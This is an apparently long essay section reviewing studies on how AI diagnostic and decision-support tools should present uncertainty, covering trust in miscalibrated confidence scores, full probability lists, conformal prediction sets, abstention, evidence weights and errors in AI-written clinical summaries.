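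People react strongly to a faulty confidence score once they can see the errors. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their decision. They then learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts because people had looked up the answers in an earlier version that used real trivia.

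Each person played 60 rounds. For a control group, the AI's confidence score was a good guide throughout, and every answer with a score above 55% was right. Another group had ten normal rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with a score of 70% or more, then 45 normal rounds. The average bet was 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that had seen the confident errors.

A third group saw five correct answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40%. Their bets also fell, but by less. After the faulty rounds, they won 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for people who had seen confident errors and 5.2 cents for the control group.

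The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Winnings from question 19 on | Average bet, last 20 questions | Right about the AI, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single error had no clear effect. After five errors, people eventually relearned how to use the score to judge the AI's answers, almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet less on their judgements.

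I don't think this lasting caution was foolish.

The participants had reason to keep distrusting the AI, because nobody had told them the fault was gone, and a tool that has failed five times with high confidence may well fail again. But the AI had recovered, so their distrust led to worse results. A hospital that fixes a faulty score faces the same problem, and may have to show staff that the new scores are accurate before they will use them.

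Mistrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors were all on mathematics, or all on trivia, bets fell most for that type but also fell for the other. A doctor who catches the tool making confident mistakes about skin conditions might likewise start to doubt its output about lungs. Whether she should depends on whether the same fault affects both, which she usually can't tell.

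The game lasted about seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction, and that real gains and losses are rarely as symmetrical as those in a ten-cent bet.

### Learning to read a distorted score

With enough practice, people can learn what a faulty confidence score means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested 200 people, who watched coloured dots move for one second and then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help participants judge whether the AI was right. They found out immediately after each judgment.

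The AI was right half the time in all four groups, and the researchers distorted its scores in different ways:

| Scores | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People shown confidence scores that were too high or too low ended up doing as well as those shown undistorted scores. Reversed scores were much harder to use. Of the participants who saw them, 44% never got reliably above chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

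Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the displayed score *c* into the person's own estimate *v* of the chance that the AI is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The number *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is how much weight the person gives to differences in the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. A negative *w* means the person treats a high score as a bad sign.

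After each round, the person compares the estimate with what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Baseline trust then moves by a fraction α of the difference:

new *b* = old *b* + α × (outcome − *v*)

The weight *w* changes in a similar way, with the difference multiplied by log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). In the group whose scores were too high, α for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer. So a person who thought the AI was 80% likely to be right and then saw it fail would lower *b* by 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.37. After a right answer α was 0.29, so people adjusted their baseline trust more strongly after failures than after successes.

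Based on the model's average values for this group, participants treated a displayed 60% as a roughly 70% chance of being right at the start, and as about a 32% chance by the end. They had stopped taking the number at face value and had learned how high it needed to be before they relied on it.

### Whether work teaches the same lesson

The participants learned under very favourable conditions. They completed 50 rounds in about nine minutes, found out the truth after each one, and saw a score that was distorted in the same way throughout. The score separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

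Doctors often can't tell whether a diagnosis was right. A doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia and sends her home may never hear from her again, and even if she recovers, she may have had a different illness. A loan officer can wait years for a default and never learns whether the applicants he turned down would have repaid. Weather forecasters get feedback sooner, since they can see the next day whether it rained.

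Chance makes it even harder for a doctor to learn how far to trust the score. Suppose a tool gives answers a 90% confidence score, but only 80% of them are right. The doctor would need to know the outcomes of about 64 such answers to be reasonably sure (two standard errors) that the gap wasn't bad luck. If the supplier updates the model in the meantime, she may have to start again.

A hospital that pools its records can collect 64 outcomes far sooner than one doctor can. It could then tell the staff how far off the scores are, but the photograph experiment suggests that this warning may make them trust the tool's good advice less. Correcting the score itself avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues prefer that solution.

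### Words, percentages and traffic lights

Some designers replace the percentage with a word. Fregosi and colleagues used labels because people without training often have trouble with probabilities and may interpret the same number differently. They note that 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another.

Using a word instead of a percentage hides that disagreement, because somebody still has to decide where "high" begins and the user can't see the cutoff. In the loan study, the high group started at 68%, which a doctor might consider alarmingly low for a diagnosis. A word is also too imprecise for some decisions. If a doctor should order a scan whenever the chance of a clot is above 3%, she can't tell from "low risk" whether the patient needs one. None of the experiments described here gave the same advice to one group in words and to another in percentages,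 so they can't show which works better.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested numbers against colours. In the study, 104 people acted as customer service staff for a company selling Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies. One group saw a decimal beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. Participants knew that the top reply was right 80% of the time. On two of the ten emails, the right reply was ranked second.

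| | First reply | Second reply (the right one) | Chose the right reply with numbers | Chose the right reply with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 6 | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Email 9 | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

On email 6, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. On email 9, both replies had yellow lights, which made them look equally plausible, and people may have read both more carefully. The other group saw scores of 0.57 and 0.43, which made one reply look better. Converting a score to a colour can therefore hide a difference or exaggerate one, depending on where the boundaries between colours are.

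Two emails are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they may have differed in difficulty. The researchers also couldn't explain why the groups differed on one email where the AI was right. The simpler traffic-light display didn't measurably reduce workload. NASA-TLX scores averaged 31.9 with traffic lights and 27.3 with numbers, a difference that was not significant.

### Experts with better evidence

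People who have other ways to judge an answer may give the score little weight. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, followed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

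Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched to an AI's answer. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. Agreement between AIs accounted for 55% of these revisions and the players' own knowledge for 35%. Confidence scores accounted for only 2%, and those revisions were right about half the time.

The players had good reason to ignore the scores. Different people had built the 16 systems, and a 90% from one didn't mean the same as a 90% from another. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing the more confident answer did little better than a coin toss. A hospital that buys tools from several suppliers could have the same problem.

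An AI's agreement can also mislead people. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Over the tournament, the players' success rate at choosing between AIs that disagreed rose from 27% to 75%. Unlike most doctors, they learned within minutes whether each answer was right.

The study was observational, so it can't show how the players would have behaved with other scores. A score may also influence people who give a different reason for their choice.

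### The user's own confidence

A doctor weighs the tool's confidence score against her own confidence, but seeing the score may also change how confident she is. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), by several of the researchers who ran the photograph experiments, reports that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. The effect could persist after people stopped using the AI, though immediate feedback on their decisions reduced it.

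A hospital doctor who sees a score of 95% may conclude that the tool is probably right, and also become surer of her own diagnosis than her reasons justify. She may then be less likely to ask a colleague or open the record. Scores that are too low could make a good doctor hesitate. Recording the doctor's own confidence before she sees the score would at least preserve an independent view.

### Whether calibration changes actions

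Nizri and colleagues tested whether correcting a score changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. On each of 20 days, they saw a forecast, rated how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In a second experiment, 175 people acted as loan officers and received a small bonus or penalty depending on whether the borrower repaid.

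Calibration alone made almost no difference to the correlation between the forecasts and people's actions, which measures whether people were more likely to cancel when the forecast was higher. Calibration kept the forecasts in essentially the same order and mainly changed their level. A person who cancels whenever the chance of rain is above 50% could therefore make much better decisions with the calibrated forecasts, while the correlation might barely change.

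The researchers also tried adjusting the forecasts for the way people respond to probabilities. They took a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, in which a stated probability *p* has the psychological weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value fitted to people in the United States, people weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. Nizri and colleagues approximately inverted this weighting formula to adjust forecasts before people see them, which raises high forecasts and lowers low ones.

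People's actions followed the adjusted forecasts significantly more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments, but people rated their trust in the system about the same with either version. The result shows that the adjustment made people respond more consistently to the forecasts, but not that they made better decisions. Adjusting the forecasts also means displaying numbers that the developers know to be inaccurate.

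### Exaggerating on purpose

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou defended presenting an AI as more confident than it is. They found in several tasks that this could make people's final decisions more accurate and make people more confident in them, and they supported the finding with simulations. The reasoning is that a score should lead people to the right action. If people give too little weight to good advice, they will still rely on it too little when shown an accurate score, and a higher score can compensate.

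The size and shape of the exaggeration matter. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the exaggeration to people's behaviour, while Li and colleagues displayed scores that were ten points too high on average, and people in their study gained less from the AI. An adjustment fitted to one group could also harm another. Exaggerated scores might help novices who ignore good advice but lead a tired doctor to accept a bad diagnosis.

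The benefit of exaggerating a confidence score might not last, either. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, partly because the earlier work did not examine how miscalibration affects people over time. Exaggeration produces more confident errors, and such errors made people in the betting game cautious. The dot experiment suggests that users who get regular feedback will learn to discount the exaggeration. The developer would then have no advantage, and new users would misread the score.

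Fregosi and colleagues object that the practice is especially risky when a person remains accountable for the decision. A doctor can't take proper responsibility for a choice if someone has altered the evidence to steer her. Li and colleagues add that a company could use the same method for its own benefit, for example to make customers rely too much on a product.

Exaggerating a score to improve one decision can also make another decision worse. In the earlier example, the tool gave pneumonia 80% and a clot 7%, and a scan was worthwhile above about 3%. Suppose the developer displays pneumonia as 95% so that doctors will start antibiotics sooner. If the other diagnoses shrink in proportion, the clot falls to just under 2%. Most patients would get the right treatment sooner, but doctors who rely on the displayed scores would not order a worthwhile scan.

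## What the first screen can show instead of one number

A doctor who saw "clot in the lung, 7%" under "pneumonia, 80%" would have a reason to order the scan. The model has already calculated both figures, so the developer only has to display them.

### The whole list of probabilities

The best-known test of this idea comes from dermatology. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose images of skin lesions. More than half were board-certified dermatologists. They chose among seven diagnoses, three of them malignant, first on their own and then with one of four kinds of help:

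| What the screen added | Accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6% | 5.6 s |
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 77.0% | 4.6 s |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 s |
| Similar past images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 s |
| The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 s |

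All three AI displays came from the same neural network, so the model's quality can't explain the difference. But the malignancy figure was also a poor fit for the task, because "84% malignant" doesn't tell a dermatologist which of the three malignant diagnoses to choose. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the display should fit the task, and that a malignancy figure might suit a simple decision such as whether to take a biopsy. The trial didn't compare the full list with "melanoma, 84%", which is closer to what the doctor sees.

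The lower rows of the list affected people's choices. Participants who disagreed with the AI's top diagnosis usually kept their own diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs.

The list did not protect users against a faulty model. When the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first, the median gain of 9.5% became a loss of 6.3%, and the list misled experts as well as beginners.

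A newer model, PanDerm, produced a similar improvement. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than two million skin images and tested it in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. When 41 clinicians saw its probabilities for seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The least skilled gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled six.

But the study compared the list with no help. No group saw PanDerm's top diagnosis with a single number, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the list and how much from having a good model. PanDerm alone scored 0.81, so clinicians who accepted its first answer would have done about as well.

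In a second PanDerm study, covering 128 skin conditions, the model alone did better than the clinicians it was helping. Yan and colleagues describe this as clinicians keeping their autonomy, but it also means they rejected much correct advice.

Comparing separate trials doesn't isolate the effect of the display format either. The review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* lists some trials that displayed the top three diagnoses and others that displayed a probability, but the trials also used different models and images.

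### How to build a prediction set

A full list works for seven diagnoses, but not for several hundred. A prediction set is a shorter list, built to contain the true answer at a rate the developer chooses. The usual method is conformal prediction. For a target of 90%, one common version works like this:

1. The developers set aside past patients, say 99, whose true diagnoses they know and whom the model did not see in training.
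2. For each patient, they rank the model's diagnoses from most to least likely and add up the probabilities until they reach the true one. If the model gave pneumonia 80% and heart failure 11%, and the patient had heart failure, her total is 0.91.
3. They sort the 99 totals and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with *n* patients and an accepted error rate α, they take the total in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
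4. For a new patient, the software goes down the model's ranking and adds diagnoses to the set until their probabilities reach the threshold.

The method assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the order in which the 100 patients arrived carries no information. Her total is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so there is at least a 90% chance that it ranks in the first 90. If it does, the set contains her true diagnosis.

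This argument holds even if the model's percentages are wrong. If the model is overconfident, true diagnoses appear further down its rankings than they should. This raises the totals in step 2, which raises the threshold and makes the sets longer.

Suppose that the threshold comes out at 0.90, and two patients both have a top diagnosis at 60%:

| | Model's probabilities | Running total | Diagnoses in the set |
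|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.95 | 2 |
| Second patient | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 4 |

A single confidence score would be the same for both patients. From the sets, the doctor can see that she is choosing between two diagnoses for the first patient and that the second patient's case is much more open.

With the same threshold, though, the set for the woman with the cough contains only pneumonia and heart failure. Their probabilities add up to 91%, so the software stops there and leaves out the clot. The method treats every missed diagnosis as equally bad, whether it is bronchitis or a clot that could kill her. Developers can raise the target or calibrate separately for each disease, but separate calibration requires data from enough past patients with clots.

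Language models can produce sets too, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) builds them for medical exam questions from the model's score for each answer option, and reserves 30% of each dataset for calibration. A tool that writes its diagnosis as free text has no fixed list of options, so its developers would first have to create one.

### What the 90% applies to

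The guarantee holds on average across patients, so this patient's set doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. As with a calibrated score, a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the tool does much worse. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that applied papers sometimes mistakenly call these sets "personalized". A guarantee for every individual patient is impossible without further assumptions about the data. Developers can get closer to it by calibrating for groups they name in advance, which again takes more data.

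The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn, and the one they did draw may be unrepresentative. With 99 patients in the sample, a tool aimed at 90% could easily end up between 84% and 96% in use. With 9,999, the range narrows to within about half a point of 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the textbook guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small, because it holds for a sample of any size. If the patients change between winter and summer, the guarantee no longer applies, just as an ordinary score stops being calibrated.

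A set can also meet its target and still be a poor list. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same cervical cell images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. Some versions of conformal prediction can also return an empty set, as *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains. A doctor would probably take an empty set for a software fault unless the screen included an explanation.

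A plain prediction set also leaves out how likely each diagnosis is. Hullman and colleagues note that the doctor must then decide for herself how to choose. She could pick the treatment whose worst outcome across the set is least bad, and a prediction set is the ideal format for a doctor this cautious. But a doctor who wants to weigh a likely mild illness against an unlikely dangerous one needs the probabilities.

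### Whether people choose better from a set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people recruited online. Participants named objects in briefly flashed photographs, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, a list that gets shorter when the model's confidence is higher. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

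On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with three fixed answers. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with the conformal sets and 55.4% with the fixed answers. Most of the benefit came on items where the set held a single answer. Nobody in the trial saw one answer with a confidence score, so it doesn't show that a set works better than a score. The model's first choice was right for 67.2% of the comments in the emotion task, so people given a set would have done better by always accepting that choice.

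*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) did include the missing comparison. About 600 people labelled 16 photographs each from a list of 1,000 possible labels. They saw no AI, its top answer with a score, its top ten answers with scores, or a prediction set without scores. Overall accuracy was 41% without AI and 63%, 64% and 66% with the three displays. These averages hide large differences between kinds of photograph:

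| Photographs | Top answer and score | Top ten and scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, sets of about 8 labels | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Blurred or snowy, easy | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Blurred or snowy, hard, sets of about 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Blurred or snowy, hard, sets of about 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

People did best with a single answer when the model was right, but worst with it on one group of pictures where the model's first choice was always wrong. With long sets, people often chose the wrong label even when the right one was included. On hard, ordinary photographs, accuracy fell to 53% when the sets averaged about 50 labels. The longest sets in the table, with 91 suggestions, did not improve on the 52% that people scored without any AI.

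The researchers chose many difficult pictures, and 12 of every 16 were distorted. In a workplace where most cases are routine, the single answer would look better than it does in these averages. Neither experiment tested professionals in their own field.

### Separating likelihood from strength of evidence

Two patients can both get a score of 80% for pneumonia even though one is missing an important test. Several professions handle such differences by reporting two ratings, one for how likely something is and one for how good the evidence is.

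US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, based on the quality and quantity of their sources and their understanding of the subject. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. An analyst can write that an attack is likely, and then explain in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because the claim comes from one source.

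The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a similar pair of scales. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree, and it uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. It normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. Unlike the intelligence analysts, it often prints both ratings together, as in "likely (high confidence)".

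In medicine, the GRADE system separates the size of a treatment's effect from the certainty of the evidence. Reviewers might estimate that a drug prevents five deaths per thousand patients and rate the certainty as low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients.

The second rating matters to the doctor mainly when she can still gather evidence. If she had to treat both patients immediately, and 80% was the right figure for each, she would treat them the same way. Since she has time for a blood test, she should order it for the patient whose diagnosis it could change.

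Some evidence suggests that readers can use this distinction. In 2018 Friedman and Zeckhauser separated "confidence" into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. National security professionals judged proposed decisions differently depending on which of the three the researchers varied. Inexperienced forecasters could also tell the three apart.

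Other results are less encouraging. Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors in 2022 and found that they gave the same likelihood word a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". The official scale gives each word one range, so even they partly merge likelihood and confidence. Ordinary readers also tend to take the likelihood words as less extreme than the IPCC intends, although a 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues across 24 countries found that printing the numbers beside the words helps.

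All of these people were reading statements, usually without a patient waiting. A tool that showed "80% confidence, low confidence" would confuse almost anyone. "Pneumonia 80%; one key test missing" makes the same distinction without making the reader learn a second scale.

### Ranges and frequencies

A range is another way to show how much evidence supports a figure. A tool that was right for 16 of 20 similar patients and one that was right for 1,600 of 2,000 would both show 80%. The first tool's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the second's from 78% to 82%.

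Ranges are most natural when the answer is a quantity. A ward manager who sees "four days in hospital, probably two to fifteen" knows not to promise the bed to another patient on day four. But people often misread ranges. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that even researchers misinterpret 95% confidence intervals, often by assuming the 95% applies to the particular interval in front of them.

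Frequency displays replace a percentage with counts of cases. In the clinic where clots are rare, a doctor who sees "90 of the 585 flagged patients have a clot" doesn't have to combine three percentages in her head. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs reviewed two decades of experiments and found that about 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities, and about 24% when given frequencies. Most people failed even with frequencies, which suggests that software should do the calculation and show "about 15 in 100".

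Designers can also show the probabilities as dots, with each dot standing for one case in 100. For the woman with the cough, 80 dots could stand for pneumonia, 11 for heart failure and seven for a clot. In a 2018 experiment on catching buses, Fernandes and colleagues found that people made better decisions about when to leave if dots showed the possible arrival times. Bus passengers only have to think about one quantity, the arrival time, so the benefit may be smaller for a list of diagnoses.

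### Flags for missing or unusual data

It is hard to decide which missing data to flag, because most patients' records lack dozens of possible results. If the screen flags every missing result, doctors will learn to ignore the flags, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

One solution is to flag a missing result only if it could change the decision. The software can check this by recalculating the probability for each plausible result. Suppose the missing test would be normal for three out of four patients like this one, which would reduce the chance of a clot to 1%, and abnormal for the fourth, which would raise it to 25%. The average is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 25% = 7%, the figure the model already gives. A scan is worthwhile when the chance of a clot is above about 3%, so a normal result would make the scan unnecessary and an abnormal one would make it urgent. The first screen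 should therefore flag the missing test. It should leave out a missing cholesterol result that could only move the chance of a clot to between 6% and 8%, because a scan would be worthwhile either way.

Unusual data is harder to catch because nothing is visibly missing. Tschandl and colleagues trained their network on carefully selected images of pigmented lesions, then tried it on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. These included blurred pictures and kinds of lesion that were not in the training images. The network's share of correct diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. A doctor who receives such a photograph should at least know that it differs from the training images.

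Prediction sets give some warning of this. In the photograph experiment, heavy blurring raised the median set size for hard pictures from 15 labels to about 60. But the sets are only a partial safeguard, because the 90% guarantee no longer holds for unfamiliar data, and a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

A trial of ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise and explain diagnostic uncertainty, suggests what flags might achieve. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports that medical experts who used it on 200 hospital cases improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertain diagnoses and by 26.3% at explaining the uncertainty. Their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate. Such experiments may understate the benefit, because participants judge a fixed record and can't order another test, as a doctor who recognised the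 uncertainty in a real hospital could.

### Tools that withhold an answer

If the tool is likely to mislead the doctor, it could show nothing. Engineers call this selective prediction, or abstention. They often estimate its benefits by simulation, assuming that when a tool shows nothing, people decide as they would have without it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute breathing failure, and decided whether to treat the patient for each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these, or none. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's scores, and the rest saw the message "the model defers to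 you" in place of the misleading ones.

The table covers only the conditions on which the AI's score was potentially harmful:

| | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing heart failure score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missing a treatment can do more harm than giving an unnecessary one in these patients, so withholding the score was not a safe default.

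The real effect could be better or worse than this. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. No hospital's software could choose that well. On the other hand, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed two percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for the others, although the study was too small to establish that difference. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors.

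A more specific message might help, such as "Heart failure not assessed: the X-ray is unreadable." This explains why the tool gave no answer and makes it clear to the doctor that the question is still open. The experiment didn't test messages like this.

Another approach uses the doctor's confidence as well as the tool's. A summary of the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which errors fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Tschandl and colleagues found a similar pattern among experts, who gained from the AI's probabilities only when they doubted their own first diagnosis. A tool that took this approach would have to ask for the doctor's view before it showed anything.

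### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The doctor names a diagnosis she is considering, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it without recommending one itself. She can then do the same for the alternatives. Miller argues that a recommendation invites people to accept or reject it, while diagnosis requires comparing hypotheses.

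One way to calculate the evidence is to ask how much more common a finding is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

weight of evidence = log₂ (P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | other diagnoses))

The first screen can show a weight for each finding, where each positive point doubles the odds of the hypothesis and each negative point halves them. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients have a fever, compared with 20% of patients with other diagnoses. Fever is four times as common with pneumonia, so its weight is log₂ 4 = +2. If an enlarged heart appears on 10% of X-rays from pneumonia patients and 40% of the others, its weight is −2. A doctor who sees both weights knows that the two findings cancel out. She could not learn this from a single score of 80%. Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent within each group. Fever and chills usually occur together,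 so counting both in full would overstate the evidence for pneumonia.

Le and colleagues tested a display of this kind in 2024. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation, and they relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also rejected good advice slightly more often.

These results are promising, but the method depends on the doctor thinking of the right hypothesis. If a clot never occurs to her, she won't ask for evidence about it, so the tool would still need to suggest hypotheses. Another problem is that language models can write a persuasive case for almost anything. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process that produced the model's answer. Links to the patient's X-ray and test results would let the doctor check the model's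 case herself.

### Whether this brings the overload back

Summaries exist because nobody can read a whole record in four minutes. Each of these alternatives adds something to the first screen, and if a designer added all of them, the doctor would again have more to read than she has time for.

Longer displays didn't always slow people down in the experiments, though. In the skin study, people answered faster with seven probabilities on the screen than with one, and faster than with no help. Similar images slowed them down by about 11 seconds and didn't improve their accuracy. With seven probabilities, the AI has already made the comparison, but the reader has to work out for herself what a page of old photographs implies. People also looked at the photographs less over time.

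Set length did matter in the photograph experiment, where sets of about 50 labels seemed to overwhelm people on ordinary pictures. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect of sets on speed. Showing less doesn't always make cases feel easier. The clinicians in the abstention study rated cases as slightly harder when the tool withheld scores (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when it showed everything (1.20).

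A first screen for the woman with the cough could read: "Pneumonia 80%, heart failure 11%, clot in the lung 7%. Blood test missing: the result could raise the clot to 25%." A doctor could still read this in a few seconds. The trials have tested lists and sets, but not with a flag for a missing test, so we can only guess how it would affect a tired doctor. Someone would also have to decide to include the clot because of the harm it can do. If the software chose the rows by probability alone, a 4% chance of a clot could rank below three harmless infections and be left off the list.

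## When the summary is text written by a language model

Many newer tools open with a paragraph instead of a diagnosis and a percentage. For the woman with the cough, it might read:

"A seventy-year-old woman has had fever, cough and shortness of breath for two days. A chest X-ray shows shadowing at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia. She had pneumonia three years ago and recovered on antibiotics."

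All three sentences in the summary are accurate and fit pneumonia, but they leave out a nurse's note that the patient's left calf is swollen and sore, a common sign of a clot that can travel to the lung. If the doctor had read that note, she would have ordered a scan.

A score also discards information, but always the same kind, so developers can work out what is missing. A language model makes a new selection for each patient, so nobody can list in advance what it will leave out. It can also add details that aren't in the record, which researchers usually call hallucinations.

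"Consistent with pneumonia" is a stock phrase from medical notes. It sounds like a considered estimate, even though the software may not have calculated a probability. Developers can't test the phrase's calibration until someone decides what probability it stands for.

### How often summaries of records go wrong

Most of the recent evaluations of AI-written clinical summaries found more omissions than invented details. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written chart summaries. It also gives figures for GPT-4 from a 2025 study of 100 emergency visits, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999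 sentences. By contrast, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports more invented details than omissions at a Japanese hospital that tried AI-drafted discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients.

| Documents | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 147 chart summaries | 46 | 5 |
| GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
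| 12,999 sentences from clinical notes | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| Japanese discharge summaries | 1 | 19 |

These figures aren't comparable, because some count errors per sentence and others per document. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. A supplier could truthfully quote either rate. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Counts also depend on what the reviewers look for, and the Japanese study was designed to evaluate hallucinations.

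Errors also differ in how much they matter. In the emergency study, individual errors were judged to have a low potential for harm on average, while Asgari and colleagues thought that 44% of the hallucinations they found could affect diagnosis or treatment. Ten of the 19 errors found in Japan were major.

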